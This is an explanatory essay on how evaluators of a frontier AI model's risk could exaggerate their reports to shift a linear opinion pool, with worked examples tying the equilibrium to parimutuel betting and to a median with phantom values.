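# Strategic reporting under a linear opinion pool: can developer-funded evaluators shift the risk estimate for a frontier model?

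## Averaging risk estimates for an AI model

A linear opinion pool combines several probability estimates into one by taking their weighted average. It goes back to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone, and it is about the simplest way to get a single figure to act on when informed people give different probabilities for the same event. When a company prepares to release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, people outside the company may try to estimate how likely it is to cause serious harm. They will rarely agree, and the record of past harm is too thin to show who is right.

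An evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that assesses the risk of its model. The probability that an evaluator really assigns to the harm is the evaluator's belief, and the probability that the evaluator submits is the report. With n evaluators, reports r₁ to rₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the pooled estimate is

P = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Whoever runs the pool sets the weights, perhaps giving more to an evaluator with a good forecasting record. If one evaluator has a weight of 0.75 and reports 2 percent, and another has a weight of 0.25 and reports 10 percent, the pooled estimate is 4 percent. With equal weights, P is the ordinary average. In either case an evaluator who raises a report by one percentage point raises the pooled estimate by one point times the evaluator's weight, and this holds anywhere on the scale.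 The rule does nothing to discount an extreme report.

Averaging risk estimates is harmless as long as participants report what they believe. In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) studied what happens when participants understand the rule and use it to pull the pooled estimate towards their own view. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the resulting reports match the stakes in a kind of betting market. Their proof relies on log utility and Nash equilibrium.

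Log utility means valuing an outcome by the logarithm of its size. Someone with log utility who owns £100 counts a doubling to £200 as a gain of 0.69 and a halving to £50 as a loss of 0.69. They are therefore indifferent to a fair coin toss between the two, even though the average result is £125. Dropping from £100 to £1 counts as a loss of 4.6, and dropping to nothing counts as an infinite loss. Someone with log utility will therefore always keep some money in reserve for any outcome they think is possible.

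A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only their own. For example, two flatmates might each control a dial that runs from 10 to 30 degrees, with the heating set to the average of the two. One wants 18 degrees and the other wants 22. If both set their dials to what they want, the flat is at 20, and the flatmate who wants 22 can get it by turning up to 26. The other then turns down to 10, which brings the flat to 18. The first responds by turning up to 30, the end of the dial, which returns the flat to 20. This is the equilibrium, because neither flatmate likes the result but neither can improve it alone. A visitor who saw only the dials would think the two had very different tastes. Chambers and colleagues suspect that similar exaggeration lies behind the polarised opinions people voice about environmental and health risks, but they offer this as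 motivation for their model and present no data on it.

### How researchers collect and combine estimates

Researchers already ask panels of experts for probabilities of AI harm. Many use some version of the Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes how experts answer separately and give written reasons, a facilitator sends round an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers until they converge. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

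The non-profit SaferAI has worked out one such procedure for AI in detail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adopts a Delphi variant called the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts first estimate alone, then discuss one another's figures and may revise their own, and the organisers combine the final estimates. For each question, an expert looks at a task from a published test of AI hacking skill, supposes that it is the hardest task some AI model can reliably solve, and estimates, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain type of malware. The expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values.

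*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure with human experts for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine took part. They estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how many attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. A full set was about 50 estimates per expert, covering about ten such factors at five levels of AI capability.

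To combine the answers, the team ran a simulation that picks one of the nine experts at random with equal probability, draws a value for every factor from that expert's stated ranges, and calculates the yearly damage. After many repetitions, the results form a mixture of the experts' views. The probability that the mixture gives to any level of damage is the plain average of the nine experts' probabilities for it, so this is a linear opinion pool with equal weights. Averaging the experts' figures for a whole attack gives a different result from averaging their figures for each step. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each step a 10 percent chance while another gives each step 50 percent. Their figures for the whole attack are 1 and 25 percent, which average to 13 percent. Averaging step by step would give 30 percent for each step and only 9 percent for the attack. The expert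 with high numbers therefore has more influence when the pool averages whole attacks.

Nine people is a small panel, and they disagreed a good deal, above all about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, which suggests an oversight. The team also tried AI models playing the part of experts, whose answers the methodology combines by arithmetic mean. On total risk the human panel estimated much larger increases, in places more than ten times larger. (Lorenz and Fritz, who also use panels of AI models, take the mean for single values and the median where the answers are skewed.)

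In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put a broader question to a much bigger panel. They recruited 272 AI experts in 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Each expert considered up to 24 risks over the following five years, and for each risk divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The published figures are panel means, so they too come from an equal-weight linear pool. The mean probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5 percent if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and 12 percent if they took pragmatic measures against the risk.

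Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. A single rater who moved from 0 to 100 percent would shift the mean by about 2.9 percentage points in the smallest group and 0.6 in the largest. Saeri and colleagues note that some panellists may hold posts in organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI, and say that anonymity and aggregate reporting limit the influence of those interests. Averaging over many raters dilutes one person's bias, but it does much less to reduce a bias that many raters share, because a shift common to all raters moves the mean by the same amount.

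The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, uses a different rule and reports the median forecast of each group it surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The panel's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, also went to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public.

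Another question was about a far more severe outcome, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid, and the probability by 2100 at 2 percent and 10 percent. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) quotes an overall expert forecast of 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. In the institute's study of AI-enabled biological risk, the median expert estimated a baseline risk of 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models gain certain capabilities.

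The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. Making the highest answer even higher raises the mean but leaves the median unchanged. When probabilities are this small, the choice between the two can change the headline figure by a factor of several.

None of these panels was a contest, and there is no sign that their members tried to push the result. But Delphi feedback, which is meant to clear up misunderstandings and expose weak reasoning, would also have helped anyone who wanted to push it, by showing them roughly where the average stood and so how far to exaggerate to move it. Saeri and colleagues showed their experts histograms of everyone's ratings before the next round, and the cybersecurity experts discussed each other's numbers before submitting their final ones. Such feedback brings a real panel partway to the condition that Chambers and colleagues assume, in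 which participants know one another's beliefs but the body that pools the reports does not.

### What decides a release today

No developer, regulator or group of evaluators is known to have decided whether to release an AI model on the basis of a pooled probability from outside evaluators. According to Murray and colleagues, the safety frameworks that leading companies publish set thresholds for what a model can do, such as how much it could help an attacker, and attach safeguards to each threshold. They set no threshold for the probability of harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, that most published attempts to estimate AI risk measure capabilities, which are a source of risk and only one input to a risk estimate.

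Regulation does not fill the gap either. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to estimate and model large-scale risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define the phrase and that experts do not agree on what it should mean. Researchers who produce pooled figures are also cautious about them. The ransomware study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, which nobody has calibrated against real frequencies.

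Risk estimates are therefore averaged in practice, but few decisions depend on the average in a way that would give anyone a reason to distort it. Unlike evaluators of a particular product, the panel members answered questions about AI in general or about hypothetical levels of capability, and no company's launch date depended on their answers.

Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers model the risks of their systems, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the result with a fixed level of tolerable risk before they certify a model for deployment. The proposal does not specify a linear pool, but a regulator who wanted one number from several disagreeing experts would need some pooling rule, and the average is the obvious candidate. Once a release depends on the pooled estimate, an evaluator who cares about the release has a reason to consider how their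 report will shift that estimate, as well as whether the report is accurate.

### Five evaluators

An invented case makes the stakes easier to follow. Five evaluators, A to E, assess the same frontier model, and each has a weight of one fifth. Their beliefs about the probability that the model will cause serious harm are:

| Evaluator | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (percent) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

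Real panels also give probabilities of a few percent, though their answers depend heavily on how severe the harm has to be. The example deliberately places four evaluators fairly close together and one well above them. If all five report sincerely, meaning that each submits their actual belief, the pooled estimate is (0.5 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 8) / 5 = 2.9 percent. E's report makes up more than half of the sum. The median would be 2 percent.

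Suppose a regulator allows a release only when the pooled estimate is below 3 percent. The model passes, but if E had reported 8.5 percent instead of 8, the estimate would have reached 3 percent and the model would have failed.

Each evaluator has a target, the pooled estimate they would most like to see. Strategic reporting means choosing a report that brings the pooled estimate as close as possible to that target. If an evaluator cares only about getting the risk right, their target is their own belief. E's target is then 8 percent, and E can move the pooled estimate there by reporting 33.5 percent while the others report sincerely. C, whose target is 2 percent, can lower the pooled estimate only to 2.5 percent, even by reporting zero. When several evaluators report strategically, each responds to what the others are doing. An evaluator who depends on the developer for money, access or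 standing may have a target below their belief. How does the pooled estimate of 2.9 percent change when all five report strategically, and when some of them depend on the developer?

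## The reporting game and its betting-market equivalent

Whether developer-funded evaluators can shift the pooled risk estimate depends on what each evaluator gains from moving it. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that averaging can reward misreporting. It is harder to say how far a panel member will go, and where the average ends up once everybody does the same. Some earlier models assumed that participants want the aggregate closer to their own belief, by a measure the modeller picks. Chambers and colleagues instead attach a decision to the pooled estimate and derive the incentive to misreport from how people value the results of that decision.

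### From the estimate to a budget

The model starts with a list of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. In the simplest case there are two, serious harm and no serious harm. Each of n evaluators has a belief, which gives every outcome a probability, and submits a report of the same form. A planner averages the reports with equal weights. Society then divides a fixed amount of wealth among the outcomes, deciding how much it will have if each one happens. A government does something like this when it splits a budget between preparations that are useful only in a disaster, such as spare hospital beds, and spending that is useful only if the disaster never comes. Chambers and colleagues intend the division to represent any public policy chosen under uncertainty.

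Everyone has log utility over society's final wealth, and society also uses log utility when it makes the division. The wealth is common property, so an outcome that is good for one evaluator is equally good for all of them, and nobody earns anything by giving a particular answer. The evaluators differ only in their beliefs. Chambers and colleagues call this disagreement "stubborn" because it does not come from differences in information. An evaluator who puts the risk at 2 percent therefore sees no reason to revise that estimate after learning that a colleague puts it at 8 percent. The evaluators know one another's beliefs, but the planner does not know any of them.

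Set total wealth at 1, and suppose that a pound of wealth costs the same in every outcome. Write P(s) for the pooled probability of outcome s and x(s) for the wealth society will have if s happens. The x(s) must add up to 1, and society chooses them to make

P(1) ln x(1) + P(2) ln x(2) + …

as large as possible. A little extra wealth in outcome s adds to utility there at the rate 1/x(s), and society thinks s will happen with probability P(s), so the expected gain is P(s)/x(s). If this ratio were higher for one outcome than for another, society could do better by moving wealth towards the higher one. At the best division the ratios are therefore all equal. Since the P(s) and the x(s) both add up to 1, the common ratio must be 1, and so x(s) = P(s). A pooled estimate of 4 percent for harm leads society to put 4 percent of its wealth there. This is Proposition 2 of the paper, a well-known property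 of log utility. When prices differ between outcomes, the share of the budget that goes to each outcome still equals its pooled probability.

This match does not hold for other kinds of utility. If people valued wealth by its square root, for example, the best division would be in proportion to the squares of the probabilities, so a pooled estimate of 20 percent for harm would put only about 6 percent of the wealth on harm. One could still calculate the pooled estimate from the division, but the two would no longer be equal.

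With log utility, then, the reports fix the wealth directly, and evaluator i, who gives outcome s the probability pᵢ(s), has the payoff

Uᵢ = pᵢ(1) ln P(1) + pᵢ(2) ln P(2) + …

where P(s) is the average of all n reports for outcome s. The evaluator weighs the outcomes by their own belief, while everyone's reports together determine what society has in each. The argument that gave x(s) = P(s) also shows that this payoff is highest when the pooled estimate equals pᵢ. In this model an evaluator's target is therefore their belief.

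The formula can also be interpreted without a budget. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way to grade forecasts, a forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Uᵢ is the score that evaluator i expects the pooled estimate to receive. So the model also describes a panel whose members all want the published figure to score well but disagree about which figure would.

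### Two evaluators

Suppose the panel has two members, Ada and Ben. Ada believes that the probability of harm is 0.2, and Ben believes that it is 0.4. There are only two outcomes, so each report is a single number, and the pooled estimate P is half the sum of the two reports. Ada's payoff is

0.2 ln P + 0.8 ln(1 − P)

and its slope as P rises is 0.2/P − 0.8/(1 − P). The slope is positive when P is below 0.2, zero at 0.2 and negative above it. Ada therefore wants P to be exactly 0.2, and on either side of that she likes P less the further away it is. To get P = 0.2 she must report 0.4 minus whatever Ben reports. In general, an evaluator's best report on a panel of two is

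2 × own belief − the other's report

or 0 if this comes out negative, or 1 if it comes out above 1. On a panel of n it is n times one's own belief minus the sum of the other reports, with the same cut-offs.

If both report sincerely, the pooled estimate is 0.3. Ada does better by reporting 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, which lowers it to 0.2. Ben then does better by reporting 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, which raises it to 0.4. To bring it back to 0.2, Ada would have to report −0.4, and since she cannot, she stays at 0. Ben already has the estimate he wants. Reports of 0 and 0.8, with a pooled estimate of 0.4, are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

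This pair of reports is the only equilibrium. If both reports were strictly between 0 and 1, each evaluator would have hit their target, so P would have to equal both 0.2 and 0.4, which is impossible. At least one report must therefore be 0 or 1, and checking those cases leaves only this pair.

Compared with sincere reporting, Ben's payoff rises from −0.696 to −0.673 and Ada's falls from −0.526 to −0.592. Ben's gain is equivalent to an increase of about 2 percent in society's wealth whatever happens, and Ada's loss is equivalent to a decrease of about 6 percent.

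Ben wins because he can report up to 0.6 above his belief, while Ada can report only 0.2 below hers. For the same reason, the evaluator with the higher belief wins whenever both beliefs are below one half. When both are above one half, the evaluator with the lower belief wins. For example, beliefs of 0.7 and 0.9 lead to reports of 0.4 and 1 and a pooled estimate of 0.7. When one belief is below one half and the other is above it, as with 0.3 and 0.8, the reports are 0 and 1 and the pooled estimate is 0.5. If both beliefs equal p, any pair of reports that adds up to 2p is an equilibrium.

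With three or more outcomes, exaggeration no longer has an obvious meaning. Someone who worries about cyberattacks can overstate that risk by lowering the probability they report for "no harm" or for some other harm, and the better choice depends on what the rest of the panel has reported. Chambers and colleagues found that an old model of horse-race betting describes the equilibrium in this general case.

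### Betting at the track

According to Freeman and Pennock's *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, the Spanish entrepreneur Joseph Oller invented parimutuel betting in 1867. Bettors put money on horses and can move it until the race begins. Afterwards, those who backed the winner share the whole pot in proportion to their bets on it. (Real tracks take a cut first, which the theory can leave out.) If a fifth of all the money is on one horse, every pound on that horse pays £5 when it wins. The share of the money on a horse therefore works as its price, and one can also read it as the crowd's probability that the horse will win.

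In *Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (1959), Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale asked what these shares would be once no bettor wanted to move any money. Brown and Lin restate the model in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*. Each bettor has a fixed budget, and the budgets add up to 1. Bettor i puts mᵢ(s) on horse s, and P(s) is the total that all bettors put on s. The bettors are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average winnings. A pound on horse s pays 1/P(s) if s wins, so bettor i expects pᵢ(s)/P(s) from it. Each bettor bets only on the horse with the highest ratio, and splits the money only if several horses tie. In equilibrium, all bettors are doing this at the odds their own bets produce. Eisenberg and Gale proved that exactly one set of equilibrium shares exists, as long as every horse has at least one bettor who thinks it can win.

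Patz and Picur (1975), in *Obtaining Consensus Probability Distributions and the Pari-Mutual Method*, work through a race with three horses and three bettors of equal wealth. The equilibrium shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the bets behind them are:

| Bettor | Belief in horses 1, 2, 3 | Expected return on £1 | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1.00, 1.50, 0 | 1/3 on horse 2 |
| Y | 3/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.50, 0.38, 0.75 | 1/3 on horse 1 |
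| Z | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1.20, 0.60, 1.20 | 1/6 on horse 1, 1/6 on horse 3 |

X thinks horses 1 and 2 are equally likely to win, but bets nothing on horse 1 because the others have bet so much on it that its payout is low. Z bets half their money on a horse they think has a one-in-five chance of winning. The plain averages of the three beliefs are 0.62, 0.28 and 0.11, so the market probability is lower than the average for the favourite and higher for both outsiders.

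Brown and Lin found the same tilt in a more general setting. In their model, bettors arrive one at a time with a dollar each and bet it on whichever horse seems the best value at the current odds. The share of the money on each horse converges, with probability 1, to its share in Eisenberg and Gale's equilibrium. With two horses and many bettors, the outsider's equilibrium share is the number p for which a fraction p of the bettors believes the outsider's chance is above p. Brown and Lin then assume that beliefs about the outsider follow a beta distribution, a common family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and prove that p is higher than the average belief. With parameters 1 and 9, for example, the average belief is 10 percent and the equilibrium share is about 17.6 percent. Brown and Lin suggest that this may partly explain why real racegoers bet too much on outsiders. On a panel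 that assesses an AI model, serious harm usually corresponds to the outsider because it is usually considered the less likely outcome.

### Why the two equilibria match

Proposition 3 of Chambers and colleagues connects the racetrack with the panel. Give each evaluator a counterpart at the track with the same belief and an equal stake of 1/n. Then a set of reports is a Nash equilibrium of the reporting game exactly when there is a betting equilibrium in which

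rᵢ(s) = n × mᵢ(s)

for every evaluator and every outcome. The pooled estimate equals the market's shares. The proof writes down what has to be true of a bettor who cannot do better, then does the same for an evaluator, and finds the same conditions.

For bettor i there is some highest expected return available at the current odds, which one can call λᵢ. The bettor is doing as well as possible when

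- pᵢ(s)/P(s) = λᵢ for every outcome on which they have money, and
- pᵢ(s)/P(s) ≤ λᵢ for every outcome on which they have none.

An evaluator has one unit of probability to spread over the outcomes, just as the bettor has a stake to spread. Raising the report for outcome s by a small amount raises P(s) by 1/n of that amount. The slope of ln P(s) is 1/P(s), so the evaluator's payoff rises at the rate pᵢ(s)/(n P(s)). If this rate is higher for outcome 1 than for outcome 2, an evaluator who has given outcome 2 a positive probability can gain by moving some of that probability to outcome 1. In equilibrium the rate must therefore be equal for all outcomes with a positive report, and no higher for outcomes with a report of zero. Multiplying the rates by n gives the bettor's two conditions.

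The totals also have to agree. A bettor's stakes add up to 1/n, so multiplying them by n gives numbers that add up to 1, as a report must. The average of the n reports for an outcome is the sum of the stakes on it, which is P(s). Conversely, dividing each report by n gives bets that add up to 1/n for each bettor and produce the same P(s). The evaluator's payoff is concave in their own report, meaning that each further shift towards an outcome raises the payoff by less than the one before, so a report that no small change can improve is the best report overall. Chambers and colleagues write the proof for evaluators who give every outcome positive probability, and extend it to beliefs of zero by continuity.

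Since a betting market has only one set of equilibrium shares, a panel with given beliefs has only one equilibrium pooled estimate, even when several sets of reports produce it. The argument also works for a pool with unequal weights, where an evaluator with a weight of 0.3 corresponds to a bettor with 30 percent of the money.

In the reporting game, evaluators with log utility behave like risk-neutral bettors, even though they dread ending up with nothing, because they share the same wealth. Ada can report 0 for harm without risking ruin because Ben's report already sets aside some of the shared wealth for that outcome. They would behave differently if each bet their own money and kept their own winnings. As Freeman and Pennock note, a bettor with log utility does best by dividing their money in proportion to their beliefs. Ada would put 20 percent of her stake on harm and Ben 40 percent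 of his, and with equal stakes the share of money on harm would be 0.3, the sincere average.

The reporting game also matches a market of idealised bettors, who treat the odds as given and ignore their own effect on them. The evaluators take full account of their effect on the pooled estimate. A shrewd bettor in a small market would likewise consider their effect on the odds, and Freeman and Pennock show that this can be profitable. In their model, each bettor reports a belief to an automatic agent, which then places the best bets for that belief. Three bettors with £1 each have beliefs of 0.4, 0.67 and 0.8 that an event will happen. The equilibrium price is 0.67, at which the middle bettor expects no profit. By claiming to believe 0.6, this bettor lowers the price to 0.6 and can expect a profit of about 6p. In simulations with forecasts from a real contest, opportunities to profit this way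 were rare and mostly disappeared as the number of bettors grew. A panel of three evaluators therefore behaves like a market of three naive bettors, and a real market of three might well reach a different price.

### What the reported number means

By the formula in Proposition 3, a report is the share of an evaluator's own stake that their counterpart at the track puts on an outcome. The sentences that follow the formula in the paper describe something different. They say that the report equals the evaluator's share of all the money on that outcome, and therefore the share of the pot that the evaluator would collect if it happened. Ada and Ben's case shows that these are different numbers. Each has a stake of 0.5, and the equilibrium price of harm is 0.4:

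| | Stake on harm | Stake on no harm | Report for harm | Share of the pot if harm happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |

At this price Ben expects to break even on a bet on either outcome, so he is willing to split his stake. He puts 0.8 of it on harm and 0.2 on no harm, which are his reports for the two outcomes and add up to 1. He is the only person with money on harm, so he would collect the whole pot if harm happens. If no harm happens, he collects a sixth of the pot, though his report for that outcome is 0.2. This is because an evaluator's share of the pot is their report for the outcome divided by the sum of everyone's reports for it, which makes the shares add up to 1 across the evaluators.

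The paper's proof uses the right expression throughout, so the slip does not affect the theorem. But the prose would mislead anyone who used it to interpret a set of reports, since a report of 0.8 does not show how many others share the concern. This version dates from May 2024, and no journal version seems to have replaced it. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (Feys, 2026) still cites it as a working paper.

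### Three outcomes, and a result that nobody likes

Ada loses when Ben wins, but with three outcomes strategic reporting can leave everyone worse off. Chambers and colleagues give an example with two evaluators. We can label the outcomes, in order, as a cyber disaster, no serious harm and a biological disaster. One evaluator believes the probabilities are (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the other believes they are (0, 1/2, 1/2). They agree that the chance of no serious harm is one half, but disagree completely about which disaster is possible.

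If both report sincerely, the pooled estimate is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The evaluator who fears a cyber disaster sees that the other has already given plenty of probability to "no serious harm", and nothing to the cyber disaster. The best response is to report (3/4, 1/4, 0), which moves the pool to (3/8, 3/8, 1/4). This raises the evaluator's own payoff from −1.04 to −0.98 and lowers the other's from −1.04 to −1.18. The other evaluator responds by moving probability from "no serious harm" to the biological disaster, reporting (0, 3/8, 5/8). The first then adjusts again, and the reports settle at

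(2/3, 1/3, 0) and (0, 1/3, 2/3)

with a pooled estimate of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The conditions from the proof confirm that this is an equilibrium. For the evaluator who fears a cyber disaster, the ratio of belief to pooled estimate is 1.5 for both outcomes with a positive report and 0 for the biological disaster. The other evaluator's ratios are the mirror image.

Each evaluator's payoff is now ln(1/3), or −1.10, down from −1.04 under sincere reporting. Each has lost the equivalent of almost 6 percent of society's wealth, and neither can recover it alone. Both believe the chance of no serious harm is one half, but the pooled estimate is now one third.

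The effect also occurs at lower probabilities. Suppose each evaluator gives their own feared disaster a 2 percent chance, "no serious harm" 98 percent, and the other disaster zero. Both put the total risk at 2 percent, so the average of their sincere reports is also 2 percent. Under the same equilibrium conditions, each evaluator reports about 3.9 percent for the disaster they fear, and the pooled estimates for the two disasters add up to 3.9 percent. With five evaluators who each fear a different disaster at 2 percent, the pooled total is 9.3 percent. If the planner had asked only for the total probability of serious harm, all the evaluators would have had the same target, and the pooled estimate would have been 2 percent. Splitting the harm into categories can therefore raise the overall estimate several times over, even though the evaluators' beliefs about the total stay the same.

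At a racetrack the same bets would waste nothing, because each bettor keeps their own winnings and the bettor who fears a cyber disaster has no use for money that pays out in a biological one. In the reporting game, everyone shares the wealth in every outcome. Both evaluators value the wealth society will have if no serious harm occurs. That wealth is a public good, meaning it benefits everyone regardless of who provides it, and the panel provides too little of it because each evaluator relies on the other to do so.

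*Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) studies donors who each divide a fixed sum among charities and care about the total each charity receives. When each donor's utility is a sum of logarithms, the donors' problem is the same as the evaluators'. An equilibrium then always exists and is unique, but it can be inefficient. In the paper's example, both donors would be happier than in equilibrium if three charities received 3, 6 and 3, the same proportions as the sincere average above. The paper also shows that when each donor values all the charities they support equally, as each evaluator here gives equal probability to two outcomes, taking turns to respond leads to the equilibrium from any starting point.

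Donors who get on well could agree to give more to their shared charity. Evaluators could agree to report sincerely, but each would then gain by breaking the agreement, and the planner, who does not know their beliefs, could not detect a breach.

This kind of waste cannot arise when there are only two outcomes, because the equilibrium estimate then always lies between the lowest and highest beliefs, and any change that pleases one evaluator displeases another. The estimate is the median of the evaluators' beliefs together with fixed numbers that depend only on the size of the panel.

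## When the only question is whether the harm occurs

Economists call these fixed numbers phantom values. On a panel of n evaluators with equal weights they are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. In Proposition 4, Chambers and colleagues prove that with only two outcomes, harm and no harm, the equilibrium pooled estimate is

median(p₁, …, pₙ, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n)

where pᵢ is evaluator i's belief about the probability of harm. The list has 2n − 1 entries, so the median is the nth in order of size. Ada and Ben's panel of two has a single phantom value, 0.5, and the median of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 is their equilibrium estimate of 0.4.

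The result looks as if someone had added n − 1 imaginary members with fixed opinions to the panel. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) traces voting rules of this type to the economist Hervé Moulin, who in 1980 added fixed ballots to the real ones and took the median of them all. In the reporting game, these fixed opinions, or phantom values, arise because a report cannot go below 0 or above 1. Evaluators who think the pooled estimate is too low raise their reports, and those who think it is too high lower theirs, until they think the estimate is right or they reach the limit. If m of the n evaluators end up at 1 and the rest at 0, the average is m/n. The phantom values are these averages, excluding 0 and 1.

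Averaging is one of many rules with this property. Yamamura (2008), in *An "Invisible Hand" in Votes*, proved that strategic voting leads to a median with phantom values under any rule that treats voters alike, can produce every result, has no sudden jumps, and shifts whenever a single vote shifts. The kth phantom value is the result when k voters choose the top of the scale and the rest choose the bottom. A regulator who replaced the average with another such rule might change the phantom values, but the panel's strategic reports would still produce a median.

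### Why the result is a median

Chambers and colleagues prove the proposition using a model of racetrack betting. They take the median as the price and check that every bettor can then place their whole stake without wanting to move it. A more direct proof works with the reports themselves. Renault and Trannoy (2005) used essentially this argument almost twenty years earlier in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, a study of votes settled by averaging.

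Suppose the reports are in equilibrium and the pooled estimate is P. An evaluator whose belief is above P must already be reporting 1, since otherwise a slightly higher report would bring the estimate closer to that belief. In the same way, an evaluator whose belief is below P must be reporting 0. Only someone whose belief is exactly P can be anywhere in between. Let a be the number of evaluators with beliefs above P, and b the number with beliefs at or above P. The reports add up to at least a and at most b, so

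a/n ≤ P ≤ b/n

P is the median of the list's 2n − 1 entries if at most n − 1 of them are above it and at most n − 1 are below it. Above P there are a beliefs and, because P is at least a/n, at most n − 1 − a phantom values, so the total is at most n − 1. Below P there are n − b beliefs and, because P is at most b/n, at most b − 1 phantom values, so the total is again at most n − 1, and P is the median.

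The regulator could also skip the game and apply the median formula directly to the reports. The rule would then be strategy-proof, meaning that no one could gain by reporting anything but their true target. *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) extends this idea to several ordered outcomes.

### The highest belief sets the estimate

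For the five evaluators from the opening example, the phantom values are 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. Together with the five beliefs, the nine entries in order are

0.5, 1, 2, 3, **8**, 20, 40, 60, 80

and the fifth is 8 percent, the highest belief on the panel. E reports 40 percent, the other four report 0, and the average is 8 percent. A, B, C and D would all like a lower estimate, but they have no lower report to give. The model, which narrowly passed the regulator's test when everyone was sincere, now fails it by a wide margin, though nobody has changed their mind about the risk.

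The panel can reach this equilibrium gradually. Suppose the evaluators start from sincere reports and take turns, in order from A to E, choosing their best response. A, B and C drop to 0, which lowers the estimate to 2.2 percent. D wants a higher estimate and raises their report from 3 to 7 percent to bring it to 3. E then goes up to 33 percent, which raises the estimate to 8. In the next round D drops to 0, and E restores the estimate to 8 by going to 40. Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013), in *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules*, proved that under averaging any such sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium, whatever the starting reports. Evaluators who see the running average between rounds could get there without knowing each other's beliefs in advance.

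The same thing happens on any panel where every belief is below 1/n. The n beliefs then come before all the phantom values in the list, so the nth entry is the highest belief. An evaluator with belief p can hold the estimate at p by reporting n × p while everyone else reports 0. This report is allowed because n × p is below 1 when p is below 1/n. The others cannot pull the estimate back down because they cannot report a probability below 0.

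The limit 1/n is 20 percent for a panel of five, about 11 percent for a panel of nine, and 5 percent for a panel of twenty. Beliefs about serious harm from a single model may well all lie below it when the panel is small. (At the other end of the scale the result is reversed. When every belief is above (n − 1)/n, the lowest belief sets the estimate.)

Strategic reporting changes whose opinion counts. An increase of one percentage point in E's belief raises the pooled estimate by 0.2 points if all five report sincerely, but by a full point if all five report strategically. In the strategic case, the beliefs of A to D could be anything from 0 to 8 percent without affecting the estimate. E's influence is still limited. If E believed the risk was 25 percent, E would report 100 percent and the estimate would stop at 20 percent, the first phantom value.

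One dissenter can override a panel that otherwise agrees. If four evaluators believe the risk is 1 percent and the fifth believes it is 15 percent, the equilibrium estimate is 15 percent. Chambers and colleagues note that this violates a condition called No Veto Power, which requires the result to match any belief held by all members or all but one. At low probabilities, only a dissenter who believes the risk is higher can override the others. If four evaluators believe it is 8 percent and the fifth believes it is 1 percent, the estimate is still 8 percent.

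A, B, C and D could not stop E by working together, because all four already report 0. A group that included E could change the result, but E would have no reason to join because the estimate is already the one E wants. In a later paper, Renault and Trannoy credit the economist Marc Bilodeau with the general result that no group can move away from an equilibrium of this game in a way that benefits all its members.

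### Larger panels

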